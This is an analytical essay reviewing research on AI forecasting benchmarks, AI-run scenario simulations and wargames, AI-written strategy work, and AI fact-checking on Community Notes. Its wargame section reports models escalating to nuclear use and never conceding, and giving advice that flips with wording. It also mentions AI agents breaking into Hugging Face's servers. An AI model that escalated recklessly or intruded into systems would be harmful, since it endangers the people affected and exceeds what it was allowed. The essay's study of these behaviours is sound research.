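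The human forecasters (Pros) compare better with the bots on individual scores. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so the benefit of averaging depends heavily on which forecasts are included.

In spring the bots were slightly ahead on numerical questions (3.47) and behind on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). There were only 21 numerical and 9 multiple-choice questions, so Metaculus advises against drawing strong conclusions from these differences.

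### A human score from July 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days to the institute's July announcement. The company's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions once, in July 2024. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. AI systems have kept improving since then but are still compared with the 2024 human score.

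The superforecasters' old score is hard to compare with the scores of today's systems because those systems answer different questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for question difficulty. For market questions, it measures difficulty by how wrong the market was. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the comparison relied on other models that shared questions with both. The institute warns that this kind of comparison becomes less reliable over time.

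Developers enter many systems, and a participant quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted that, with enough attempts, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

A reader commenting on *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and crowds usually beat their members. This seems right, and it makes the AI result more impressive. But some AI entries combine several models, and the superforecasters could not talk to each other.

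FutureEval avoids most of these problems. Its Pros are currently forecasting on the same questions as the bots, and the Pro team faces a bot team that Metaculus chose using separate questions. Two consecutive comparisons still ended in near-ties, so it is hard to dismiss the ForecastBench result as a product of the 2024 snapshot. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that Pros had won every comparison "by a large margin". That was accurate for the four seasons then available, but the spring results greatly weakened it as evidence of a Pro advantage.

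The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have come out by early December. Good Judgment doubts that the round will fix much if it keeps the previous format. It would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their forecasts on questions that real decision-makers ask.

### The market price in the prompt

On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants to the main leaderboard can see the market price from ten days earlier. GPT-4.5 mostly repeated that price, submitting it exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the correlation between its forecasts and the prices was 0.994. Cassi's system does more forecasting of its own, but checking against the market improved its early-2026 score by nearly 0.01, more than half its gap to the superforecasters at the time.

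*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, without which a few entries would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the market if tested alone, by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points respectively, and Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because others had singled them out beforehand.

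Dominus describes this as entrants losing to the price they were shown, which is slightly too harsh. The test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the one in the prompt and noticeably more accurate. Even against the older price, though, about three-quarters of leaderboard entries still scored no better than they would have by copying it.

The human forecasters also saw the market prices, and some used them, so copying prices cannot alone explain how an AI system matched the humans. Copying matters more for judging how AI systems would perform on questions without a market price. The institute runs its own plain models, without search, both with and without the price. On market questions, they scored 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, still below the 70.9 they would have got by copying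 it. A system with good search should score much higher than 51.5 on an unpriced question, but ForecastBench gives little indication of how much higher.

In a related test, the *Financial Times* had an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment reports that the system only matched the market and, according to its written reasoning for one meeting, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

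In a later comparison, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment's forecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101. Both figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call. The result is suggestive, but the races are not fully independent tests. The superforecasters were more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, which they did, and one good guess about the national mood could account for all of it.

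### Questions about AI strategy

A government planning for advanced AI would want to know whether a rival will keep a treaty, what effects a new law will have, or how soon AI systems will be running AI research. These questions may take years to resolve, are hard to define, and often have no prediction market. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The same concern applies to AI systems, since the spring FutureEval questions all resolved within about five months and no AI system has a ten-year track record.

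Rare events are another weak spot, partly because the Brier score penalizes underestimating them only slightly. Suppose each disaster in a set has a 10% chance of happening, and a forecaster gives each of them 1%. The average score gets worse by only (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081, about half of AI systems' yearly improvement, but a government relying on those forecasts would prepare for a tenth of the real danger. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, the same mistake lowers the average score by about 14 points, more than the bots' whole deficit in 2024. Someone choosing a forecaster for catastrophic risks should therefore care a lot about which score it did well on.

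In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked two commercial systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are putting money and effort into such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at, and admitted that this looked bad.

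The doubt is reasonable, even if it looks a bit like motivated reasoning. There has never been such a treaty, so there is no obvious base rate. The forecast can also affect the outcome, because if funders believe a forecast of 1% and give up, the treaty becomes less likely. One system's forecast is also more than twice the other's, and no current benchmark could show which is right. That difference could change whether a campaign is worth its cost.

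Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, before the end of the year. One 5% event coming true is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but a long run of errors in the same direction suggests that the Metaculus prompt's reminder that the world changes slowly is bad advice for forecasting AI. Some experts Alexander spoke to did not think there was a problem.

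Policymakers usually want conditional forecasts, such as how the number of serious AI incidents would change if a country passed a particular law. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. It is working on a new measurement.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about a policy's effect. Countries may pass strict AI laws because they have just had serious incidents, and more incidents may follow for the same reason. A forecaster could then correctly predict more incidents in countries with strict laws, even if the laws reduce them. To find a law's own effect, a system would have to compare cases that are alike in every other important way. AI can work through far more combinations of circumstances than a human team would, but nobody can observe what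 would have happened without the law. The institute gets around this by testing systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows.

### Ambient superforecasting

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) include "ambient superforecasting", a tool that would make forecasts about as easy to get as search results. In one example, a user asks how good British AI will be in two years. The tool turns this into several precise questions, perhaps with the user's help. It runs a specialised forecasting system on each, possibly using the user's private data as well as public sources. It then reports the results in plain language and explains how the questions it answered might differ from what the user meant.

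That last step matters most for a question as vague as the minister's about China. An accurate probability for the wrong question could do more harm than no forecast, because it looks precise. Forethought also suggests that the tool should warn users about topics where its record is weak. Forethought acknowledges that current language models often fail to detect when a question is unlike any they have handled before, and that some of the most important questions are of this kind.

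Parts of the tool already exist. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it produced an estimate of 7%, with reasons and 212 sources. Preseen's system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2040, and they might agree because they all made the same mistake. The lower price is a more solid finding, since a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more.

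The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't get meaningfully better than people at forecasting, at least for geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance and trained humans are already near the limit of accuracy. Parity in 2026 fits that prediction, but it also fits a trend that is about to pass the human level. Even if AI forecasters never get better than people, their low cost could matter. A ministry that could afford three forecasts a year can now afford hundreds, including one for each version of a policy it is considering.

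de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks this could fix a long-standing weakness of forecasting. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that decision-makers have never known what to do with a lone probability. They need to know why something is likely, what would change it, and how the alternatives compare, and an AI system can keep answering such questions. (Simulated scenarios serve a similar purpose.) Forethought expects governments and companies to use these tools before the public does, and worries that those able to pay for more computing power would get better foresight than everyone else.

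### Who uses the forecasts

Traders are the clearest users so far. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Researchers have begun to use the systems too. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which sets forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of human experts and the Metaculus community.

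It is harder to find a government or an AI company that has said publicly that an AI forecast influenced one of its decisions. Alexander notes that Google DeepMind has used human superforecasters to predict risks from one of its models. American intelligence agencies have funded research on human crowd forecasting, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urges them to use it more. *LLMs to Fill the Void* makes a similar proposal for language models. Agencies may be using AI forecasting systems in secret, and traders also have good reasons not to disclose any use.

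Accuracy may not be the main obstacle to forecasts having an impact. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* argues that prediction markets already give accurate forecasts on many questions and have had almost no impact. It proposes publishing forecasts prominently, with reasoning good enough to persuade people who have a lot invested in the opposite view. That is a much higher standard than a good Brier score, and none of the benchmarks test for it. Forethought adds that someone inside the organisation has to stake their own reputation on the tool.

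Harford worries that officials who are handed a ready-made forecast will miss much of the value of forecasting, which comes from having to think a question through. Tetlock and his colleagues also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Officials could keep some of these benefits by writing down their own probabilities before looking at the AI system's.

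## Simulated scenarios and AI-written strategy research

The AI forecasts of a US-China treaty to slow AI would not help an official make one more likely. Planners traditionally use scenarios for that. A group works through several ways events could unfold, often by playing the governments and companies involved, and looks for the decisions that matter most. This takes experts, facilitators and a lot of senior people's time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on just six sessions of an exercise in which participants faced an AI crisis and recommended a course of action to the US president. Forethought proposes "scenario planning on tap", in which AI systems would play out a situation hundreds of times and report what drove the results.

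### From a proposal to five hundred runs

Suppose an adviser enters a proposal under which the United States and China each promise that, for two years, they will not train any AI model with more than 10^27 calculations. The tool then prompts the adviser for details the proposal leaves open, such as whether inspectors can visit data centres and whether the limit covers military projects. The adviser can fix each answer or let it vary between runs.

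The tool then picks the actors, which in this example might be the two governments, the leading AI company in each country, a chip manufacturer and an intelligence agency. A language model plays each one, like a person in a role-playing game. Every turn covers three months, and each model describes what its actor does in that time.

A separate AI system, the "game master", decides what happens as a result. If a company starts a secret training run while the agency is looking for one, the game master decides whether the agency finds it. Concordia, an existing framework for simulations with language models, has a game master that keeps track of the state of the world and turns the actors' descriptions into outcomes (*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, 2026).

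Eight turns make one run. After 500 runs, other AI systems search the records for turning points. Suppose the limit survives in 160 (80%) of the 200 runs where both governments admit inspectors within six months, and in 150 (50%) of the other 300. Inspectors may not explain the whole gap, because governments already on good terms may be more likely to admit them. As researchers do with *Freeciv*, the tool can go back to a saved point in those 300 runs, make both governments admit inspectors, and continue the simulation. If survival then rises only to 60%, the inspectors account for about a third of the 30-point gap.

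All of this describes the simulated world, but Forethought thinks the tool could be useful even without strong validation, if it leads people to consider possibilities they would otherwise have missed. But a reader with experience in foresight work, commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, worried that officials who receive four finished options may never hear a fifth that a colleague with inside knowledge would have raised.

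One compromise is to have people play some of the roles. In a June 2026 wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic, human players faced an AI-powered adversary for five turns, covering about 24 hours. The organisers assessed whether the adversary's behaviour fitted recognisable patterns of Russian strategy, according to NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026).

### How a game master's errors spread

Suppose the game master gives the agency a 30% chance per quarter of finding a secret training run, when the real chance is 10%. The agency would catch a year-long secret training run 76% of the time in the simulation (1 − 0.7⁴), but only 34% of the time in reality (1 − 0.9⁴). If all 500 simulation runs included such a violation, the random error in the simulated rate would be about four points, but the rate would still be 42 points too high. More simulation runs would reduce the random error but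 not the error caused by the game master's 30% assumption.

Such a bias also affects how the other models act. If the simulated agency usually catches cheats, the models playing companies will cheat less, and the limit will look more stable than it really is, whichever version of the proposal is being tested. Forethought acknowledges that biases in the game master would distort everything that follows from its judgements, and hopes that better AI forecasters could improve those judgements. That seems plausible for elections or prices, but forecasters have almost no past cases to learn from when predicting whether a secret training run would be detected.

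*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reports the most direct test of an AI referee. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine games about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the games, players stated the odds that an action would work, the referee turned these into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls fixed and changed only the referee.

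Repeating the whole job with the same language model changed 14–16% of outcomes when the model set the targets freely, but only 3–6% when it started from a rulebook's number and could adjust it. Switching to another company's model changed more outcomes than a repeat run did, by about three percentage points, but nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

A user could easily miss these changes. A panel of four models reversed the rulebook's result for 40 actions, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so total successes rose only from 271 to 279. The models' confidence and disagreement were not useful warnings either. In 1,511 individual rulings, no model's confidence fell low enough to count as "not sure", and how much the models disagreed had almost no relation to whether they departed from the rulebook.

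Conclusions that depended on many rulings held up better. In every referee's first run, players adopted a condition on releasing future AI agents in all nine games, a result that rested on 190 rulings. A conclusion about whether the next generation of agents would resume its predecessors' work rested on only 15, and its frequency changed every time a model repeated the refereeing. For the training limit, the adviser should therefore ask how many rulings a supposed turning point depends on. If the outcome depends entirely on whether the agency finds one secret training run, it mostly reflects the game master's judgment.

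Epstein measured consistency and had no correct answers to check against. A rulebook that always set detection at 30% would be perfectly consistent even if that figure were wrong. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) has the same limitation. It compared an AI referee with three human referees on 500 wargame decisions, and the AI's agreement with them averaged 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The AI was also at least ten times as fast. If these results hold up, AI could replace human referees in many exercises. But human referees are also guessing when the subject is a treaty nobody has tried, so agreement with them doesn't show that the AI is right.

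### Checking scenarios against the record

Scenario tools are harder to test than forecasting systems, which answer hundreds of separate questions that can eventually be checked. A scenario tool describes many paths, of which at most one will happen. If a proposed treaty limit survives in 62% of simulated runs, the outcome of a single real treaty cannot show whether that figure was right, and if governments reject the proposal there is no outcome to check. Forethought suggests partial substitutes for real outcomes, such as replaying historical events, checking for consistency and comparing the results with expert judgement.

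Simulating a historical event is a weak test of a model's predictions, because its training data includes how the event ended. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) reports 60 simulations of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, of which 93% ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. In the 43 runs with four steps, the last step always matched a published game-theory account of the crisis. The first three steps, which would matter most to a planner, matched it only 54%, 44% and 35% of the time, even though there were only four kinds of step to choose from.

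*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by using an old OpenAI model whose training data ended in September 2021 and testing it on policies from 2024 onwards. That model is much weaker than anyone would use today. The team also found only three usable cases of failure, because a bill counts as failed only once its legislature adjourns. They have set aside 68 predictions about pending measures to score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027, which should be a cleaner test.

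Their main comparison goes to the heart of Forethought's design. The task was to predict whether a policy would help or harm each group it affected. A single model that considered all the groups together scored 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Separate models that each played one actor scored 0.65, and three rounds of messages between them brought this up to 0.70. Role-play made the predictions worse. (It might still be better at showing how a policy leads to a result, which the benchmark doesn't score.)

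The simulated actors in the role-play also formed 77 coalitions, none of which included actors from both the United States and China. When Le and colleagues instructed the models to seek partners from the other country, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. This is a problem for anyone simulating a limit agreed between the two countries, because one sentence in the prompt could decide whether the treaty looks hopeless or about as likely as not.

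A simulated outcome that resembles real events can still differ from them in important ways. The models playing NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other on a US programme that gives researchers computing power. Both companies did contribute to the government's programme, NVIDIA with $30 million and Microsoft with $20 million, but they made separate commitments rather than forming a partnership.

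### Language models as leaders in a crisis

In separate work, researchers have tested how models behave when they play or advise governments. In an early example, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had off-the-shelf models run nations in simulated crises and scored how far the models escalated. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes this method as the closest precedent for its own.

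*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven AI models from 2024, all since replaced, on 66,473 questions. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, worked with the company Scale AI to produce the questions by swapping different countries into 400 expert-written scenarios. The questions have no answer key because experts disagree about when a state should escalate, but comparing a model's answers across countries can still reveal bias. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. If such a model played both sides in a simulation of the training limit, the American adviser would be rehearsing against an unusually mild China.

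In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let models play against each other for longer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and informed only the side whose choice it had replaced.

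| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, but all-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

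Those figures justify some alarm, but Payne built the games around extreme crises with winners and losers, so compromise had little to offer. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so part of the models' character came from the script. Only AI models played, so there is no human result for comparison. Scenarios also varied along with the deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

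How much GPT-5.2 changed under a deadline matters more for choosing an adviser than the total amount of nuclear use. Its typical peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. A ministry that had tested it only in crises without a deadline would have thought it too cautious.

Wording can have a similar effect even when the situation stays the same. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country on the last move of a game in which a nuclear launch always won and the enemy could not retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 97% of runs when its side was losing and 40% when it was already winning easily. It never recommended launching when the same easy win was described in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the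 40% to 93%, a change almost as large as the 57-point difference between losing and winning easily.

The prompt stated that the models' leaders expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians. Touchent presented it as an academic game partly because some models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The rates are therefore weak evidence of what a model would tell a real president. They do show that a government should ask a model the same question in several forms and distrust the advice if it changes. Consistent advice can still be bad, since five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

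Comparisons with people are rarer. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models matched the students' choices 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random picks would match roughly 17–33% of the time, and the models did hardly better than chance in the second round. Students are an imperfect stand-in for foreign ministers, and a model that disagrees with them may be right. But the players in a scenario tool need to behave like the real actors over many rounds, and in this study the models' resemblance to the students mostly disappeared after the first round.

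These experiments matter more for simulation than for advice. An adviser can ask a model to list the costs of an action, argue the other side or explain a concession, and then reject the answer. In an automated scenario, the model's choice becomes an event that later events build on. If the AI players never conceded, the training limit would look harder to negotiate than it is.

### Strategy papers written by AI

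AI systems can also write strategic analysis directly, without role-play. Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that existing technology is good enough to build systems for high-level strategic work, and that few people are trying. He says the commentators his circles trust most rely on public information and careful thought, which an AI system can also use. He adds that executives spend less than a fifth of their time on strategy, so their success is weak evidence that they have a rare talent for it.

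AI improves fastest where software can check the answer, as in mathematics, but Gooen points out that it has also improved at parts of programming that are hard to check, such as writing simple code that others can maintain. For strategy, he suggests testing how well a system forecasts, plays complicated strategy games and predicts what particular experts would conclude after deliberating. The last test would reward a system for repeating the experts' mistakes. Another idea, from the discussion below the essay, is to have a trusted AI system grade today's recommendations ten years from now. The grades could improve later systems, but they would come too late for anyone deciding on a training limit now.

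Gooen makes a convincing case that the work is feasible, but he is modest about its value. He writes that bad decisions often come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, and that someone has often already recommended the right move. The bargaining over New York's RAISE Act fits that description. Gooen guesses that a 20% improvement in a company's overall strategy might raise its profits by only 0.5%.

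*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an organisation in which a strategist can get people to follow a strategy either by persuading them or by having authority over them. The model assumes that AI is strong where data are plentiful and less credible where decisions depend on judgement. AI therefore needs the least formal authority where its analysis is best, because people will act on it anyway. AI governance has few data and depends heavily on judgement, so on this model an AI strategist would need formal authority to have its advice followed on the questions where that advice is hardest to check. This seems a good reason to keep it as an adviser.

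In *AI as Strategist*, a chapter with the same title, Mazarr (2026) imagines rival governments that all rely on such systems. He hypothesises that strategy would become a continuous exchange of dozens of moves a day, too fast for leaders to follow, and that leaders would be afraid to step in. In small trials with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, he found that even models aware of the risk could be drawn into a spiral of escalation. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, but it is consistent with an episode in Payne's games, where Claude noted that it might be underestimating the risks and escalated sharply on the same turn.

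Some researchers have started to automate the design of AI policy itself. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, began with measures that members of the public had suggested against three harms from AI in the media. For political manipulation there were 31 measures, which makes 2^31 possible packages, or just over two billion. Their software searches these with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best packages, mixes and alters them, and repeats. It gives each package a score:

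score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. To estimate harm reduction, a language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if the package were in force, and a model tuned to match ordinary people's ratings then scores how severe and widespread the harm is in the rewritten stories. The research team rated the costs, and members of the public rated how much they agreed with each measure and how urgent it was. Requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI had the lowest possible cost and a support score of 19.74 out of 21. The search chose a few low-cost, popular measures when the weights were equal, and many more measures when most of the weight was on harm reduction.

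Barnett and colleagues measure quality by agreement with what people believe would reduce harm, and they are clear that this differs from actual harm reduction. The language model that rewrites the stories also acts as the game master, because it determines how well each policy works. Searching through two billion packages makes its mistakes worse, because the winner will often be a package that the system overrates. The method seems helpful when used as the team recommends, to give people a varied set of options to discuss, but the top score alone is poor evidence for a law.

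Strategy research also needs facts about what others are doing now. Forethought's sketch of automated open-source intelligence combines a database of organisations and people with a system that compares each news story against it and summarises the likely motives. If a Chinese AI company bought land next to a power station, the tool might list three explanations with the evidence for each. Plausible explanations are easy to produce, but public sources often cannot show which is correct. Forethought also expects such tools to encourage people to be more selective about what they reveal. For example, a government that planned to break the training limit would have good reason to make its public information look reassuring.

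## AI fact-checking and tools that track who is reliable

It usually takes much longer to check a claim than to make one, so people can mislead the public with little effort. Forethought's sketches include five tools that would use AI to make checking easy too. Forethought groups them under "collective epistemics", meaning the ways a society works out what to believe.

Suppose the head of an AI company tells legislators that its newest model "passed independent safety testing". With "community notes for everything", a small card would appear beside that quote on any website. An AI system would write the card, perhaps pointing out that the testers had only four days with the model. A classifier would then predict whether a broad range of readers would find the card helpful. Forethought roughly estimates that this would cost 1 to 10 cents for a text the length of a tweet, which is trivial if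 thousands of people read it.

Rhetoric highlighting deals with the wording. The tool would split the speech into stated and implied claims, compare them with the documents the speaker cites, and underline anything misleading. It might flag the word "independent" if the company had paid the testers and could stop them from publishing. Checking wording this way costs more. In Forethought's example, someone reads 600 sentences in an hour and the tool uses 5,000 tokens (word fragments) on each, so an hour's reading takes 3 million tokens and costs between $1 and hundreds of dollars. That could be worthwhile for a bill or a widely read article, but not for everything a person reads.

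Provenance tracing would follow the claim back from a news story to a press release to the testers' report, so that a reader could see where "passed two of five tests" became "passed". Forethought warns that errors could build up from link to link. If an AI system gets each link right 95% of the time, it gets a five-link chain entirely right only 77% of the time.

A reliability tracker would collect a speaker's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each type separately. Someone who only says obvious things would score very well, which is also a weakness of raw Brier scores. Forethought suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. The checker can make mistakes and still rank speakers correctly, provided its error rates are the same for everyone. For example, if it misjudges 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones,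 a speaker who is right 95% of the time scores 86% and one who is right 70% of the time scores 66%. The ranking may be wrong if the checker misjudges one party's claims more often.

The last tool tests the AI systems that people might ask about the speech. A "flip test" replaces only the company's name with a rival's. If a model rates the claim more favourably when it is attributed to the model's own developer, the model is biased. Similar tests check whether a model changes its judgement to flatter the user, and whether events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

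### When honesty pays

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from deterring misleading claims, because people will expect to be caught. It compares honesty to corruption. When lying is common, nobody is surprised enough to punish it, so liars continue to benefit. When lying is rare, people investigate suspicious claims, and liars end up worse off. Either state can sustain itself, and Forethought hopes that easy fact-checking could move a society from the first to the second.

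Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misleading claim gains the executive 1 unit of support but loses them 5 if the whole audience finds out and acts on it. An AI checker catches 90% of such claims. Half the audience sees its warnings, half of those people trust them, and half of those who trust them act. The expected loss is 5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.56 units, so the executive still gains by misleading people. A perfect checker would only raise the loss to 0.63. But if everyone saw the 90% checker's warnings, the loss would be 1.13, more than the executive gains from the claim.

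False alarms weaken the incentive to be honest, because honest speakers lose support too. If the checker also flags 20% of honest claims, an honest speaker in that last case can expect to lose 0.25 units. The extra loss from misleading people drops to 0.88 units, so speakers again gain more by lying than by being honest.

Once a checker is fairly accurate, its effect depends mostly on whether people look at it, trust it and act on it. Forethought accepts that most people won't seek out such tools, and suggests building them into platforms people already use or giving them to experts. It also expects unreliable speakers to attack the checker and perhaps build rival ones. Getting people to act may be hardest, since a voter can accept that a candidate lied and still prefer that candidate to the opponent.

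X's Community Notes offers some evidence on this. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes raised the odds of authors deleting their misleading posts by 103%. Readers and authors evidently respond to notes, but authors who delete a post after a note appears were not deterred from writing it, and Forethought's argument depends on deterrence.

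### How Community Notes chooses what to display

An early version of Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, endorsed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A coordinated group could exploit that rule, and a large group with shared beliefs could approve a misleading note in good faith. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

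predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's score. The software estimates the viewpoints from patterns in past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or right.

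Suppose 16 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 4 have a viewpoint of +1, all are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.3. The 16 rate note A helpful (1) and the 4 rate it unhelpful (0). The formula fits these ratings if the note's viewpoint is −0.5 and its score is 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller. Note B is rated helpful by 12 of the 16 and 3 of the 4, which is 75% of each side. It has a viewpoint of 0 and a score of 0.45, because 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75. X has used a display threshold of about 0.4, so B would appear and A would not, although 80% of all raters found A helpful and only 75% found B helpful.

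The real system estimates all these numbers together from millions of ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, point out that it also pulls each note's score towards zero, and that a note with few ratings has too little data to offset this. A good note that arrives late can therefore fail just because too few people have rated it.

Agreement across a political divide is only a proxy for truth. A false claim could pass if both sides believe it, and a true one will probably fail if one side rejects it. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, which is reassuring for a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. AI policy could be harder because the viewpoints mostly track left and right. A note on AI might win support from both sides and still divide people who want to slow AI development from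 those who don't.

The rule also makes it easier to block a note than to force one through. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note had reached "helpful" status within about three hours and lost it after about a day. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other.

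### AI writers and human raters

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025, some weeks after opening the programme to AI writers. A lead engineer at X has credited the first approved AI note to the bot that the Future of Life Foundation helped to fund, and nathanpmyoung describes how the bot worked. When enough users requested a note on a post, the bot sent the post to a Perplexity search model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a note from the results. Claude then checked that the linked page supported the draft, and rejected the draft if the post was sarcastic or the correction was minor.

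Another filter rejected notes saying that something had not happened. The bot wrote such notes too often, even though it had seen only a few search results. Its instructions gave the example of rumours that Donald Trump had died. A bad note would call the rumours false, while a good one would say that Reuters reported Trump was seen golfing on 29 August 2025.

By November an AI writer had contributed more notes to Community Notes than anyone else, according to Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*. Of its 1,143 notes, 174 (15%) were rated helpful, compared with 105 (24%) of the 443 written by the leading human. Larger comparisons have had mixed results.

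| Study and measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute: share of all notes displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street Institute: share rated helpful among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker: share displayed, same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: average score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers every note from September 2025 to March 2026, but AI writers could only choose from posts that users had flagged, while people could write about any post. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November to January and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed those human notes at twice the rate of human notes in R Street's data, so much of the AI advantage in the first row of the table probably comes from the choice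 of posts.

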